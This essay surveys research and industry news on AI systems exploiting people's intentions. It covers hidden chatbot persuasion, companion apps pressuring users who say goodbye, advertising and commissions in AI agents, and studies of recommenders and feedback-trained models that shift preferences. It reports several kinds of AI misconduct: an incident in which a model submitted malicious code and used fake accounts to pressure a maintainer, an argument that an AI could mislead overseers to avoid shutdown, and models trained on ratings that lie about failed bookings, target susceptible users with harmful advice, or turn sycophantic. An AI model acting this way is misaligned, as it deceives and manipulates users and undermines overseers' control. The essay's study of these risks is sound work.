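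After eight weeks, these people had moved by about 0.05 points on a five-point scale. Another group used an unmodified chatbot for the same eight weeks and then had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income, which moved them by 0.49 points. In a ballot measure on the question, the hidden arguments would have shifted about 1% of votes and the open conversation 21%. The 0.05-point shift was just large enough to distinguish from chance, but the 1% estimate is too imprecise to rule out zero.

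The main obstacle was that the chatbot had few opportunities to bring up basic income. After five weeks it had done so with only a third of the people it was supposed to persuade, so the researchers added an economics news story and suggested topics to the app. Even then, 40% never encountered the subject. When it did come up, the chatbot typically spent 54 words on it, compared with 212 in the open conversation. The researchers estimate that people who did hear the hidden arguments moved by about 0.09 points, far less than after an open conversation. People whose conversations offered more openings heard more of the arguments but were no more persuaded.

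An earlier test on the same platform suggests that the setting mattered more than the secrecy. The researchers paid people to discuss social media with the chatbot, which secretly favoured social media in some of the conversations. Relative to the normal spread of answers, this bias moved opinions about half as much as the open conversation about basic income did, and more than half of the effect remained three weeks later.

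Users who received the hidden arguments were also slightly more likely to call the chatbot biased, and less willing to recommend it or keep using it. Velez and colleagues conclude that a company would find it difficult to persuade people both effectively and secretly just by changing its chatbot's instructions. They had chosen an issue on which opinions should be easy to change, so hidden persuasion about abortion or a presidential election would probably have less effect. But they kept the arguments mild and did not train the model to persuade, as a determined company might.

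### When the user wants to leave

Companion apps, which offer an AI friend or partner, are the clearest example of exploiting a known intention. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) studied what happens when a user says goodbye. An app can detect this intention with simple methods. The researchers found goodbyes in real chat records by searching for 60 expressions such as "gtg" and "ttyl". Between 11% and 23% of conversations contained a goodbye, as did more than half of the longest ones.

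They then tested six popular apps with 1,200 goodbyes. In 37% of cases, the AI companion replied with emotional pressure, such as "You're leaving already?" or an offer to show the user a selfie. GPT-4o played the user, and each conversation lasted only four exchanges, so the figure describes how the apps respond to new users. It may be higher or lower for someone who has talked to the same companion for a year.

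In experiments with 3,300 American adults, such replies made people up to 14 times as active in the chat after saying goodbye. People usually write little after a goodbye, so even a large multiple can be a small increase. They stayed out of curiosity or anger rather than enjoyment. The tactics also made people more inclined to give up the app and criticise it to others. Needy and coercive replies had the strongest such effect, which gives companies some reason to use gentler ones.

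### What carries over to daily life

Eight weeks of hidden argument had only a small effect, which is reassuring about politics but much less so about shopping. Basic income seldom comes up in conversation, but people ask a personal agent for advice on meals, travel and purchases, so it doesn't have to create occasions to influence them. The book experiment is a better guide to these cases, though it involved a cheap product and a choice that few people cared about.

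Most of the experiments also studied people who had not yet decided. A shopper looking for a novel has at most a half-formed intention, and an opinion about basic income is not an intention. Only the goodbye experiments tested people who had announced a plan, and the effect was to delay them. There is little evidence that a chatbot can talk people out of a settled plan, such as seeing a film with friends. None of the experiments measured habits, though an agent that suggests a takeaway every Thursday might influence people more through repetition than through argument.

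In these studies, people's opinions returned most of the way to where they started within months, and eight weeks of hidden argument produced no clear sign of a growing effect. But a seller needs the influence to last only until the customer pays, and an agent that talks to its user every day can renew it. Nobody has yet run a randomised experiment on persuasion by a personal agent over a year or more.

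Paid participants may be easier to persuade than ordinary users because the payment keeps them reading. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that a 14-minute political conversation is hard to reproduce when people aren't paid to take part. But ordinary users may trust an assistant that has been useful for months. In the eight-week experiment, the hidden arguments had a larger effect on people who already trusted the chatbot, though the difference could easily be due to chance. In the study of relationship advice, people felt closer to the chatbot within days even when it had no memory, so an agent might gain trust just from being used.

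Competition is probably the most important difference between these experiments and ordinary life. Each participant dealt with one persuader, and the researchers often restricted other sources. Salvi and colleagues asked their shoppers not to look the books up online, and Akbulut and colleagues did not let participants leave the browser window. In ordinary life, people also hear from friends, reviewers and rival sellers. These other sources should weaken a chatbot that persuades by talking down the alternatives, since a second assistant could describe the same books fairly.

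That protection depends on people continuing to consult other sources. After five days of relationship advice, people whose chatbot had a memory felt less comfortable asking friends, acquaintances and experts for advice, as did people whose chatbot knew nothing about them. Akbulut and colleagues had no group without a chatbot, so they can't be sure that the chatbot caused the change. Personal agents could reduce competition more directly, because they can search, compare and buy for the user. A user who delegates all three steps will hear about the other books only if the agent mentions them.

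## Who would have a reason to exploit intentions

An AI agent that shops for its user also chooses which sellers get the user's money. Sellers therefore have a reason to pay for its recommendations, and the company that runs it has a reason to accept. Companies have the most obvious motive, but political campaigns and governments would also like to know what people plan to do. Some researchers think a capable AI system might exploit that knowledge for its own ends.

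### Two intention economies

The phrase "intention economy" originally described a market that served customers. Searls proposed it in *The Intention Economy* in March 2006, while listening to talks about the "attention economy" at a technology conference. He complained that the speakers all saw markets from the seller's side. A friend of his had just paid Google for a handful of clicks on an advertisement that had been shown about a hundred thousand times. Searls wanted customers to announce what they intended to buy and let sellers compete. For example, someone going skiing in Park City could tell every car-rental firm the dates, ask for a four-wheel drive without insurance and wait for offers.

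Twenty years later, Searls thinks AI agents could make this practical. If an agent has a clear order and a budget, sellers have nothing to guess and little to manipulate. But in ProjectVRM's *The original and the eventual intention economy* (2026), he says an agent is truly personal only if the individual owns and operates it. He calls today's assistants "friendly suction cups on the tentacles of giants" because they run inside large companies' systems.

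The Canadian education researcher Stephen Downes doubts that people can declare their wants in this way, because much of what they know about themselves is tacit. People can easily specify a four-wheel drive, but not a good evening out. When people can't say what they want, the agent has to infer it, so it matters even more who controls the agent.

In *Beware the Intention Economy* (Harvard Data Science Review, 2024), Chaudhary and Penn use the phrase "intention economy" for almost the opposite arrangement. In their version, a chatbot draws out what someone wants through conversation, and the company records this and combines it with other data to forecast the person's plans. The chatbot then adapts its vocabulary, politics and level of flattery to steer that person's decisions. Advertisers bid for the chance to influence them. They can already buy people's current attention or book a billboard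 for next month. In an intention economy, they could also bid on "possible futures", such as the film an overworked user might agree to see.

In the University of Cambridge announcement of the paper, Chaudhary predicts that targeting persistent intentions will be "extremely profitable for advertisers". That fits Bratman's account of intentions as settled plans.

Chaudhary and Penn's evidence came mostly from what technology companies had said and published. In 2023, OpenAI asked for data that "expresses human intention". A product director at Shopify, which runs online shops for other businesses, spoke of using chatbots to get the user's intent explicitly. The head of the chip maker Nvidia talked about using language models to work out intentions and desires. Meta released a dataset for recognising human intent in 2021, and Apple gave developers a tool called App Intents that can predict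 and suggest a user's future actions.

This evidence shows that companies are interested in intentions, but not that a market for them exists. OpenAI was looking for training data. In Apple's tool, "intent" is mainly a programmer's word for something an app can do, such as starting a playlist. Chaudhary and Penn conceded that, when they wrote, the intention economy was "more aspiration than reality". *Will AI bring an intention economy* (2025), a Conversable Economist blog post on the paper, expresses some doubt that the idea is new, since Vance Packard had described in *The Hidden Persuaders* (1957) how businesses manipulate people's desires.

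### Advertising inside chatbots

Part of that aspiration is now an ordinary business. In 2024, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the combination of advertising and AI "uniquely unsettling". In January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would test advertisements in the United States on its free and $8 plans. NYU Stern's *OpenAI's New Business Model* (2026) attributes the change to internal projections that the company would lose $14 billion by the end of 2026. By 31 August, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026), tens of thousands of advertisers were bringing in revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year.

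OpenAI has described how it chooses advertisements for ChatGPT. According to the summary in EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026), software turns the conversation into search queries and looks for advertisements that might match. A language model interprets the conversation and proposes candidates, other programs check them, and an auction decides which one appears and at what price. Osmundson's *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (2026) reports that the model interprets intent across several turns of a conversation. OpenAI's guide for advertisers, *Ads in ChatGPT*, lists the "intent of the current conversation" among the signals it uses.

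An example with invented numbers shows why knowing people's intentions is worth money. In a second-price auction like this one, the winner pays roughly what it takes to beat the runner-up. Suppose two car-rental firms bid $4 and $3 a click and their advertisements are equally relevant. The first firm wins and pays about $3 a click. If OpenAI shows the advertisement to everyone who mentions skiing and 1% of them click, it earns $30 per thousand showings. If the model can pick out the people who are ready to book and 4% of them click, it earns $120.

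OpenAI already infers users' intentions and sells advertising based on them. It has not said that it sells forecasts of what a user will want next week. Pogorelec (2026) explains in *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about* that the choice of advertisement depends on the current topic, the user's rough location and device type, unless the user agrees to personalised advertisements. Advertisers see only totals, such as the number of clicks.

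OpenAI also denies that it steers users. In *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026), it promised that advertisements would never influence ChatGPT's answers, that it would not sell users' data and that it would not optimise for time spent in the app. OpenAI says the advertising system runs on separate models and code. If so, the promise about answers is more believable, because advertisers could not buy more favourable answers. But the separation would not prevent OpenAI from training ChatGPT to ask more questions about shopping, which would create more places for advertisements.

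Several newer features come closer to the system Chaudhary and Penn expected, in which companies combine what a chatbot knows with "brokered bids". In the autumn OpenAI signed deals with two advertising brokers, according to The Information's *OpenAI Sign Deals With Magnite, PubMatic to Fill Unused ChatGPT Ad Space*. Advertisers can now bid through the brokers, but OpenAI still decides which advertisements appear, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Adds Magnite and PubMatic as ChatGPT Ad Buying Channels* (2026). OpenAI can also rewrite an advertiser's headline or change its link to make the advertisement more relevant, as MediaPost's *OpenAI Unveils New, Autonomous Ad Enhancements* (2026) reported in October.

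OpenAI is still testing the feature that most resembles the experiments on persuasion. In September, its *Reimagining advertising with AI* introduced Sponsored Agents, which let users who click on an advertisement talk to an agent sponsored by the business. These users know they are dealing with a seller, but in the e-book experiment a warning and clear labels did little to make the chatbot less persuasive.

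None of this is evidence that the advertisements work well. MediaPost's *ChatGPT Ads Reaches $1B* (2026) reports that advertising agencies were complaining on LinkedIn about poor results days before OpenAI announced its $1 billion figure. Disappointed advertisers might leave, or press OpenAI for more personal data and more prominent placement.

### Agents that buy for their users

An agent that buys things for its user doesn't need to show them advertisements. In *Who Gets Paid When AI Does the Shopping?*, Immerman and Rodriguez (2026), who write for the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, imagine someone asking an assistant to order dinner. The assistant has the person's budget, diet and arrival time, so it picks a restaurant and arranges delivery without the person seeing a sponsored listing. Immerman and Rodriguez conclude that an assistant can threaten Amazon's profits without owning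 warehouses if it becomes the place where people decide what to buy. The company behind the assistant could then charge sellers for access to those decisions.

The practice is much more modest so far. On 13 November, OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) announced a way for dots to pay for things without seeing the user's card details, starting with Pro subscribers in the United States. Steele (2026), in *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases*, explains that users still review each item and the total, then approve the payment with a check such as a fingerprint. OpenAI expects users to delegate more over time, but its forecasts about shopping have been unreliable. Inquisitr's *ChatGPT Wallet lets AI agents shop and pay for Pro users* (2026) reports that the company launched an "Instant Checkout" in autumn 2025 and quickly moved away from it.

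Commissions are also mostly still at the planning stage. Owen (2026), citing CNBC, reports in *What ChatGPT Wallet means for OpenAI's revenue* that OpenAI takes no cut of these purchases for now. Sunny K S reports in *Meta's Muse AI* that Mark Zuckerberg has told investors he wants Muse to earn money from transaction fees and subscriptions.

A commission can reward an AI company for steering users, depending on how the company sets it. Suppose an agent's user would be happiest in a $100 hotel room, and another hotel nearby charges $120. If both hotels pay the agent's maker 3%, sending the user to the more expensive one earns an extra 60 cents, which is hardly worth the risk of a complaint. If the more expensive hotel offers 15%, the maker gets $18 instead of $3. A flat fee per booking would remove this incentive. If sellers can raise the fee to win more bookings, they are bidding in an auction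 for the user's decision, much like the one Chaudhary and Penn feared.

Shops have their own interests to protect. In September Amazon banned Muse while Shopify welcomed it, and Immerman and Rodriguez point out that Shopify has no large advertising business to lose. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Knock. Retailers Decide How Wide to Open the Door* (2026) found retailers divided over how much access to give such agents. When Muse and Dots reached Britain, The Media Leader's *Will Muse and Dots change shopping as we know it?* (2026) reported that advertisers did not yet know how the agents would treat their marketing.

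Sellers can also exploit an intention through the price they charge, as the cinema did with its ticket. The US Federal Trade Commission reported in January 2025 that firms advising retailers could use a shopper's location, browsing history and even mouse movements to tailor prices and offers. The firms it examined had at least 250 clients. In one of its hypothetical examples, a shop works out that a customer is a new parent and shows them more expensive baby thermometers first. The study did not establish how often shops use what they know about a person to charge them more than someone else.

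Shoppers can't easily tell whether a price is based on their personal data. In December 2025, Consumer Reports and the campaign group Groundwork Collaborative had volunteers look up the same groceries on the delivery service Instacart at the same time, and some prices differed by as much as 23%. Instacart replied that these were random tests that used no personal data, then ended them. A shopper who sees only one price can't tell whether it is personal or part of a random test, or even whether other people are paying less.

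### What holds companies back

Steering customers can cost a company more than it earns. Suppose the hotel commission brings in an extra $15, and the user pays $20 a month for the agent, or $240 a year. If the user would cancel after discovering the trick, the company loses money on average whenever the chance of discovery is above 15/240, or about 6%. The user might also tell friends or journalists, which would make steering even riskier.

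A company loses much less when a user who pays nothing leaves than when a subscriber does. OpenAI earns $1 billion a year from advertising and has more than a billion weekly users, which works out to about a dollar a year for each. A company that could earn $15 by misdirecting such a user once would profit even if the user left the next day. Subscriptions therefore protect subscribers well but do little for everyone else, unless a scandal over misdirecting free users would drive subscribers away too.

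At present, the agents with the most information about people's intentions do not carry OpenAI's advertising. Dots come only with plans that have no advertisements, and Meta has promised to keep Muse's conversations separate from its own advertising. This separation may not last. In June, Battelle (2026) discussed in *Wait, Chat Is Dead?* a Financial Times report that OpenAI wanted to replace the chat box with an agent that would "automatically understand users' intentions". He wondered what would happen to the advertising, from which the company had predicted more than $100 billion only two months earlier. If agents replace chat on the free plan, OpenAI will have to put advertisements in them, charge sellers some other way or give up the money.

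AI companies have a reason to keep the trust of both users and advertisers. Axios' *OpenAI launches self-serve ad platform* (2026) argues that the market can't grow much unless AI companies persuade both groups that it is unbiased. But fear of losing trust only restrains behaviour that people can detect, and in the e-book experiment most shoppers failed to spot what the chatbot was promoting. That fear will probably deter a company from crude favouritism that a journalist could expose by asking the same question a hundred times. It is a much weaker deterrent to suggestions that differ for every user, because nobody else can check what a particular user ought to have been told.

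Competition helps users when a rival makes its money in another way. Two days before OpenAI announced its ads, Google said it had no current plans for any in its Gemini app (Goldman, 2026, *ChatGPT tests ads as a new era of AI begins*). Users who disliked ads could have switched to Gemini. But Axios cites a forecast that AI's share of American spending on search advertising will rise from 0.7% to 13.6% by 2029, so every large company will be tempted to sell ads. Switching also becomes harder as an agent builds up years of memories and connections to a user's accounts.

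The threat of a lawsuit deters a company most when the company has made a specific promise. If OpenAI secretly sold better answers, a regulator could point to its written statement that it doesn't. The regulator would have a harder time bringing a case over an agent that merely learned to send its suggestions late in the evening, because no document would record a decision to deceive.

Agents that bargain for the user are the most promising of these counterweights. Muse already negotiates, and an agent that compares twenty sellers in a minute removes much of sellers' advantage over customers who are tired or in a hurry. Such an agent will work best when the user knows what they want, the purchase is easy to specify, and its maker earns the same whichever seller wins. It also needs access to the shops, and one large shop may be able to shut it out. To bargain well, an agent must know the most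 its user would pay, which is the information a seller would most like to buy.

### Campaigns and governments

A political campaign may gain as much from changing whether people vote as from changing their opinions. In 2020 the British programme Channel 4 News obtained a database of almost 200 million Americans that Donald Trump's campaign had used in 2016. The campaign had sorted voters in the contested states into groups for online advertising and labelled one group "Deterrence". The group included 3.5 million Black Americans, and the campaign's chief data scientist had publicly described its members as people the campaign hoped would not vote. Trump's team dismissed the report, and nobody has shown how many people stayed at home as a result.

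The case predates chatbots, but it shows that a campaign can want to exploit people's intention to vote even if it doesn't change their political opinions. Experiments on hidden political persuasion don't rule this out, because they measured opinions, not whether people carried out a plan. A campaign would still struggle to use someone else's assistant for this. OpenAI says it keeps advertisements away from political conversations, and a company caught helping one party would lose customers who support the other.

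Governments have less need to persuade people. A government that learns of a planned protest can close the square or arrest the organisers the night before. It can also demand companies' records, so a company that wants to protect its users can do so only as far as the law allows it to refuse. Subscriptions and competition do little to restrain a government, and elections and courts restrain it only where they work.

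### AI systems with aims of their own

The remaining candidate is the AI system itself. Steve Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that sufficiently capable systems would tend to protect themselves and acquire resources, whatever goals their designers had given them. Philosophers now call this idea instrumental convergence. A system can't finish its task if someone switches it off, so avoiding shutdown is useful for almost any task, even if the system has no malice and no wish to survive for its own sake.

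Suppose a system has a 90% chance of reaching its goal if people leave it running and no chance if they stop it. If there is a 30% chance that they will stop it, its chance of success is 0.7 × 0.9, or 63%. If it can reassure, distract or mislead them so that the chance of being stopped falls to 10%, its chance of success rises to 81%. The calculation is the same whether the system's goal is to cure a disease or to sell hotel rooms. Knowing people's intentions would be especially valuable to such a system, because it would need to find out who was thinking of stopping it before they did so.

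The argument shows that a system can have a reason to exploit people's intentions, but the system may never act on it. To do so, it has to plan far enough ahead to treat its overseers as obstacles, and influencing them has to be easier than doing the work. Most of a personal agent's errands take only minutes, and asking permission is usually the quickest way to complete them. Developers can also train a system to value being stoppable, which gives it less reason to influence its overseers, although nobody can yet verify that such training holds in every situation.

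The UK AI Security Institute (October 2026), in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, reported that during a cybersecurity test in July, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute said that no harm resulted. When it replayed the scenario, the model attacked no less often after being told that the target was a real, unrelated person, even though it often answered, when asked separately, that such an attack would be harmful.

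Sceptics think people read too much into stories like this one. Amanda Gefter, in Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026), argues that tales of AI systems that want to survive and manipulate people reveal more about the people who tell them than about language models. Her main example is the story that GPT-4 hired a human worker to solve a puzzle meant to keep out robots, and falsely claimed to have poor eyesight. The historian Yuval Noah Harari has told it on television as proof that AI can manipulate people. Gefter calls his version "wildly misleading", and the researchers who ran the experiment did give the model a lot of help.

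Her warning also applies to the incident with the maintainer. The institute had switched off the model's safeguards against cyberattacks, and the model was presumably pursuing its assigned task. It had also learned from a great deal of human writing in which people use false identities to pressure others. It may have continued that pattern without wanting anything, so the incident is poor evidence that an AI system has aims nobody gave it.

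A maintainer who receives messages from several invented people is under the same pressure whether the sender has motives or is imitating someone who would. That harm is enough to justify precautions, but knowing what explains the behaviour helps predict what will happen next. A model that copies a pattern from its training should stop when the situation no longer resembles the pattern, whereas one that pursues a goal should switch to another method when the first is blocked. Researchers can test for this by blocking one method after another, much as they could change a user's bedtime to see whether an agent was timing its suggestions around it.

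## How a system trained to please can change what people want

A personal agent could narrow its user's life even if neither the agent nor its maker intended to exploit the user. If the maker trains the agent to earn the user's approval, training will equally reward it for getting better at finding what the user wants and for leading the user to want things that are easier to find.

An example with invented numbers shows how the second way can earn more approval. A user with varied tastes approves of 60% of an agent's film suggestions, or 120 over 200 evenings. The same user would approve of 90% if they cared only for thrillers, because good thrillers are easy to find. An agent that pushes thrillers for the first 20 evenings might please the user on only 10 of them. But if the user has become a thriller fan by then, the other 180 evenings bring 162 approvals, for a total of 172. Training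 that counts approval over the whole period will favour the agent that changed the user's taste, even if nobody planned it. The result is a preference shift, a change in what a person wants caused by the system that should be serving their wants.

### Why following intentions may not be enough

In *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency*, Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023) argue that people could lose control even to AI systems that are truthful, seek no power and understand human intentions perfectly. Safety researchers often define a well-behaved system as one whose actions people would judge acceptable. Mitelut and colleagues object that this definition treats people's judgement as fixed, even though the system may have helped to form it. By "intentions" they mean goals and values in general, so their argument is about preferences at least as much as settled plans.

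They start from the premise that biology and society shape what people intend. Few people would deny this, but it is not a reason to fear AI in particular. A reader of their online summary replied that cities, religions and mass media also wear down people's agency.

Their next premise is that people can't reliably tell when something has shaped their intentions, because feeling in control of a choice is different from being its cause. They think the feeling evolved as a rough guide to real control, and that it could persist while a far more capable AI system took that control away. The e-book experiment supports the premise for single choices, since few shoppers spotted what the persuasive chatbot was promoting. But some users of companion apps stayed in the chat out of anger after the app pressed them not to leave, so people notice some pressure.

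The third premise is that a system whose objective is to serve people's current intentions has no separate incentive to keep their other options open. For example, an agent might cancel a concert newsletter that its user has ignored for a year. This fits the user's present intentions, but it also removes one way they might have started going to concerts again, and the objective includes no penalty for that.

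In 2023, Mitelut and colleagues concluded that such systems are guaranteed to favour goals that are easy to satisfy and to steadily reduce the range of things people might choose. Their premises support only the claim that this could happen, because a system with no reason to protect an option may also have no reason to remove it. *Position*, the version they published in 2024, argues more cautiously that following human intent is not enough and that developers "may" need to protect agency as a separate goal.

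### Four options worth the same

To show how the loss could happen, Mitelut and colleagues simulated a person who repeatedly chooses among four options. Some options are more likely to pay than others, but all are worth the same in the long run, so no way of choosing is better than another. The following illustrative payoffs fit that description.

| Payoff | Chance of paying | Average value per try | Chance of getting nothing in ten tries |
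|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 1 | 0% |
| 4 | 25% | 1 | 6% |
| 10 | 10% | 1 | 35% |
| 100 | 1% | 1 | 90% |

Someone who has tried these options only a few times could still come to favour one of them. Ten tries of the last option will probably bring nothing, which makes it look worthless. If any of those tries brings something, the total is at least 100, and the option looks far better than the others.

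In the full simulation, the options' values also drift at random, and an AI system adds a push, 1/200 as strong as the random influence, to the value of the option it currently favours. Within 10,000 steps, one option had crowded out the rest. Much the same happened when the researchers froze the system's knowledge of the person's values at the start, a safeguard that others had proposed for recommender systems. The simulated person also earned much more in total than without the AI, so a measure of their satisfaction would have shown an improvement.

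Such small pushes matter because they add up, while random ones mostly cancel out. In a simplified example, the system pushes one option up by 0.005 at every step, which totals 50 after 10,000 steps. Over the same period, random pushes of size 1, up as often as down, typically leave a net change of about 100, the square root of the number of steps. The two effects are equal at 40,000 steps, at about 200 each. After a million steps, the steady pushes total 5,000 and the random ones about 1,000.

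But at 10,000 steps the random pushes are still twice as strong as the steady ones, so this sum can't fully explain the simulation's result. A learner who picks whatever seems best will turn a modest lead in value into a very large lead in choices, which is probably part of the explanation. Chance alone could also put one option well ahead for a time. The system adds a consistent direction, and the sum assumes that it keeps the same favourite throughout. If it divided its pushes equally among the four options, none would gain on the others.

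### A limit on lost options

Mitelut and colleagues propose that AI systems should calculate the effect of their actions on people's future options separately from the reward they earn. A system would receive a penalty whenever an action removed one of a person's possible goals or made it less valuable. Developers could limit how much value an option may lose, and the strictest limit would allow no loss.

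Such a limit would be hard to enforce from outside. In the simplified sum, an observer who saw only the changing values would need about 160,000 steps before the steady pushes added up to twice the typical random change. The company could detect the pushes much sooner by recording them or by comparing users who receive them with users who don't.

A strict limit would also prevent some useful help. Someone quitting smoking wants cigarettes to become less attractive, but an assistant that helped with this would break the rule. Mitelut and colleagues would have AI systems judge such effects, because they think people's own judgements will become unreliable. People would then give up control of those judgements to protect their control of other decisions.

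Another reader of the summary objected that people already value having good options, so a system that learned human values properly would protect those options without a special rule. The reply was that a system balancing many values may trade this one away for others, and that human values are flexible enough for people to get used to the loss. The reply is plausible, but the simulation can't show whether it is right, because the simulated person has no preference for keeping options open.

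Real people also get bored and look for novelty. In the simplified sum, if each choice of the favourite option lowered its value by 0.01, boredom would outweigh a push of 0.005. If a rival adviser pushed another option equally hard, neither option would gain on the other. People can also resist on purpose, for instance by going to a concert because an agent keeps suggesting films. The result depends on Mitelut and colleagues' assumption that the system's suggestions raise the value of what it suggests. The simulation shows that weak, steady influence can have large effects, but not how often it does in real life.

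### A recommender that moves its users

A year before that paper, *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) showed in more detail how the incentive could arise in recommender systems, the programs that choose what people see on video sites and social media. It compared a recommender that optimised for the best response to its next selection with one that optimised for engagement over a whole series of selections. Engagement here means how much a user values an item, given their preferences at that moment.

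The simulated users' tastes were points on a dial from 0 to 360 degrees, all starting near 130. In two other regions of the dial, users chose more consistently, so a recommender could get more engagement from them. At each step, users' tastes tended to move towards ones that would be easier to satisfy with what they expected to see. This rule is adapted from an economic theory in which people partly choose their own preferences.

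The recommender that planned ahead drove users away from their starting point and gathered them in one part of the dial. The other recommender did the same, but more weakly. Carroll and colleagues then scored the items users had chosen against three sets of preferences: those users held at the time, those they started with, and those they would have developed under random recommendations.

| Recommender | Preferences at the time | Initial preferences | Preferences under random recommendations |
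|---|---|---|---|
| Maximises the next response | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Maximises long-term engagement | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Plans ahead, with a penalty for shifting preferences | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-term recommender scored highest on the usual measure of engagement. Judged by the users' initial preferences, however, the items it led them to choose had slightly negative value. A company that measured only engagement would have counted the preference shift as a success.

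The penalised recommender earned extra reward when users' choices also suited their initial preferences and the preferences they would have had under random recommendations. It predictably scored well on these measures, since the researchers trained it on them. The more useful result is that engagement fell by about 30% compared with the unpenalised long-term recommender. A company that depends on advertising would be reluctant to lose that much.

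The researchers also tried to predict how a recommender would change users' preferences before a company deploys it. They trained a model on 7,500 records of users' past choices and used it to simulate how preferences would develop under a new recommender. The model's scores were sometimes far off, but it ranked the recommenders correctly. The method needs a reasonably good account of how preferences lead to choices, which is hard to get for real people.

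Carroll and colleagues deliberately built a setting in which a system could do better by shifting users' preferences, and they say that not every real setting will be like this. The study shows that a system trained for long-term results can learn to shift preferences when doing so improves those results. It is not evidence that YouTube or Netflix has changed anyone's taste in this way.

### When the system can change the reward

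Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) extended the problem from recommenders to all kinds of AI systems in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. Reinforcement learning usually assumes one fixed reward function, but their model lets the reward depend on the person's state of mind, including their beliefs, emotions and preferences, which the system's actions can change.

In one of their examples, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories. He doesn't want to see them, so the first one scores −100. But it turns him into a believer, and each later one scores +100. The total is zero after two steps and +100 after three. A system that adds up Bob's reactions as they occur will therefore convert him whenever it plans at least three steps ahead, even though he objected at the start.

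The researchers proved a general version of this for simple cases where the change goes only one way. If the average reward after the change is higher than the best average without it, any system that plans far enough ahead will do best by making the change, because the continuing gain eventually outweighs the one-time loss of reward.

Shorter planning would prevent the system from converting Bob, but it would encourage other kinds of influence. Clickbait gets an immediate response but makes people trust the site less later, so a system that considers only the next click will choose it. YouTube explored longer planning partly to avoid clickbait. Carroll and colleagues therefore conclude that no planning length removes every incentive to influence people.

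Language models can have a similar problem. In the standard method, called reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers after reading them. By then, the answers may have flattered or persuaded them. Training then rewards whatever they approve of, even if they would have objected to it beforehand.

### Learning whom to mislead

Later that year, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested what a language model would learn from users' ratings. The experiment started with a small model from Meta that already had safety training. Other language models played the users, and training reinforced replies that earned a thumbs up and discouraged those that earned a thumbs down.

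Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. When a booking tool failed, the model learned to tell users, who couldn't check, that it had booked their ticket. Sometimes it talked them out of the trip instead, with questions such as "are you sure you want to go to New York with this weather?" In therapy-like conversations, it learned to encourage users who wanted to take drugs or steal, because these users rated encouragement highly.

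Most real people would presumably not reward a chatbot for such advice, so the researchers made only 2% of the therapy users susceptible. The model learned to recognise these users from their descriptions and encouraged them, while still giving everyone else sensible advice. This also happened when the descriptions did not say outright that the person was gullible.

A hypothetical example shows why training favours this. Suppose 20 of 1,000 users are susceptible. Sensible advice gets a thumbs up from 80% of ordinary users and 20% of susceptible ones, for a total of 788. Encouraging everyone gets a thumbs up from only 5% of ordinary users and 90% of susceptible ones, for a total of 67. Giving the 980 ordinary users sensible advice and encouraging the other 20 gets 802. The gain is less than 2%, but the model loses no approval from ordinary users, who see no change.

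That makes the behaviour hard to find. Standard tests for sycophancy, the habit of telling people what they want to hear, showed no difference between the original model and the one that targeted 2% of users. Adding ordinary safety examples to the training data improved the test scores but did little to stop the harmful advice in the therapy conversations, even when those examples made up three-quarters of the data. The researchers also had another AI model remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often helped, but in the booking task the model being trained stopped lying and instead learned to discourage people from booking, which is harder to detect.

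When the researchers gave the model a private space to write out its reasoning, it nearly always justified the harmful advice as being good for the user. Written reasoning doesn't always reflect how a model arrives at an answer, so this is weak evidence of an intention to manipulate. But it suggests that a company could not rely on the reasoning to reveal the problem.

The experiment used simulated users, and the researchers had written some of them to be susceptible. Larger models, with up to 27 billion adjustable numbers, learned similar behaviour, though they too are small and old by today's standards. Conversations lasted only one or two exchanges. The researchers also tried training over as many as ten, but the training was too unstable to increase the harm much. The simulated therapy users already wanted to do the harmful thing. The study is good evidence that feedback training can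 teach a model to exploit particular people, but it did not test whether the model could change what they wanted over months.

### Agreement in ordinary chatbots

A milder version of the problem reached the public on 25 April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the update validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing it on 28 April. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

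OpenAI had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra reward in training. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes the company as saying that the changes had weakened the main reward signal and that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". Some testers had felt that the model was slightly off, but *The User Is Always… a Genius!* reports that OpenAI went ahead because users rated it well in trials against the old version. So a large company did train on the kind of signal that Williams and colleagues had warned about a few months earlier, and its users' approval counted in favour of a worse model. However, the update lasted only a few days, and there is no evidence that it changed what anyone wanted.

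Researchers have since worked out how training turns a slight bias in people's ratings into a stronger habit in the model. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) cites an analysis of existing ratings, which found that people were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's views. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, considered a user who states a false belief and a model that can either agree or correct them. In the simplest case, all agreeing answers earn one reward and all corrections another. Training then changes the odds of agreement as follows:

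new odds = old odds × e^(β × gap)

The gap is the extra reward the model gets for agreeing rather than correcting, and β measures how hard the training pushes the model towards high rewards. Suppose the model agrees with the false belief 30% of the time before training, and the gap is 0.5. After training, it will agree about 54% of the time if β is 2 and about 76% of the time if β is 4, even though the raters' bias is the same. A model that almost never agreed before training will change little, because there is hardly any agreement to amplify.

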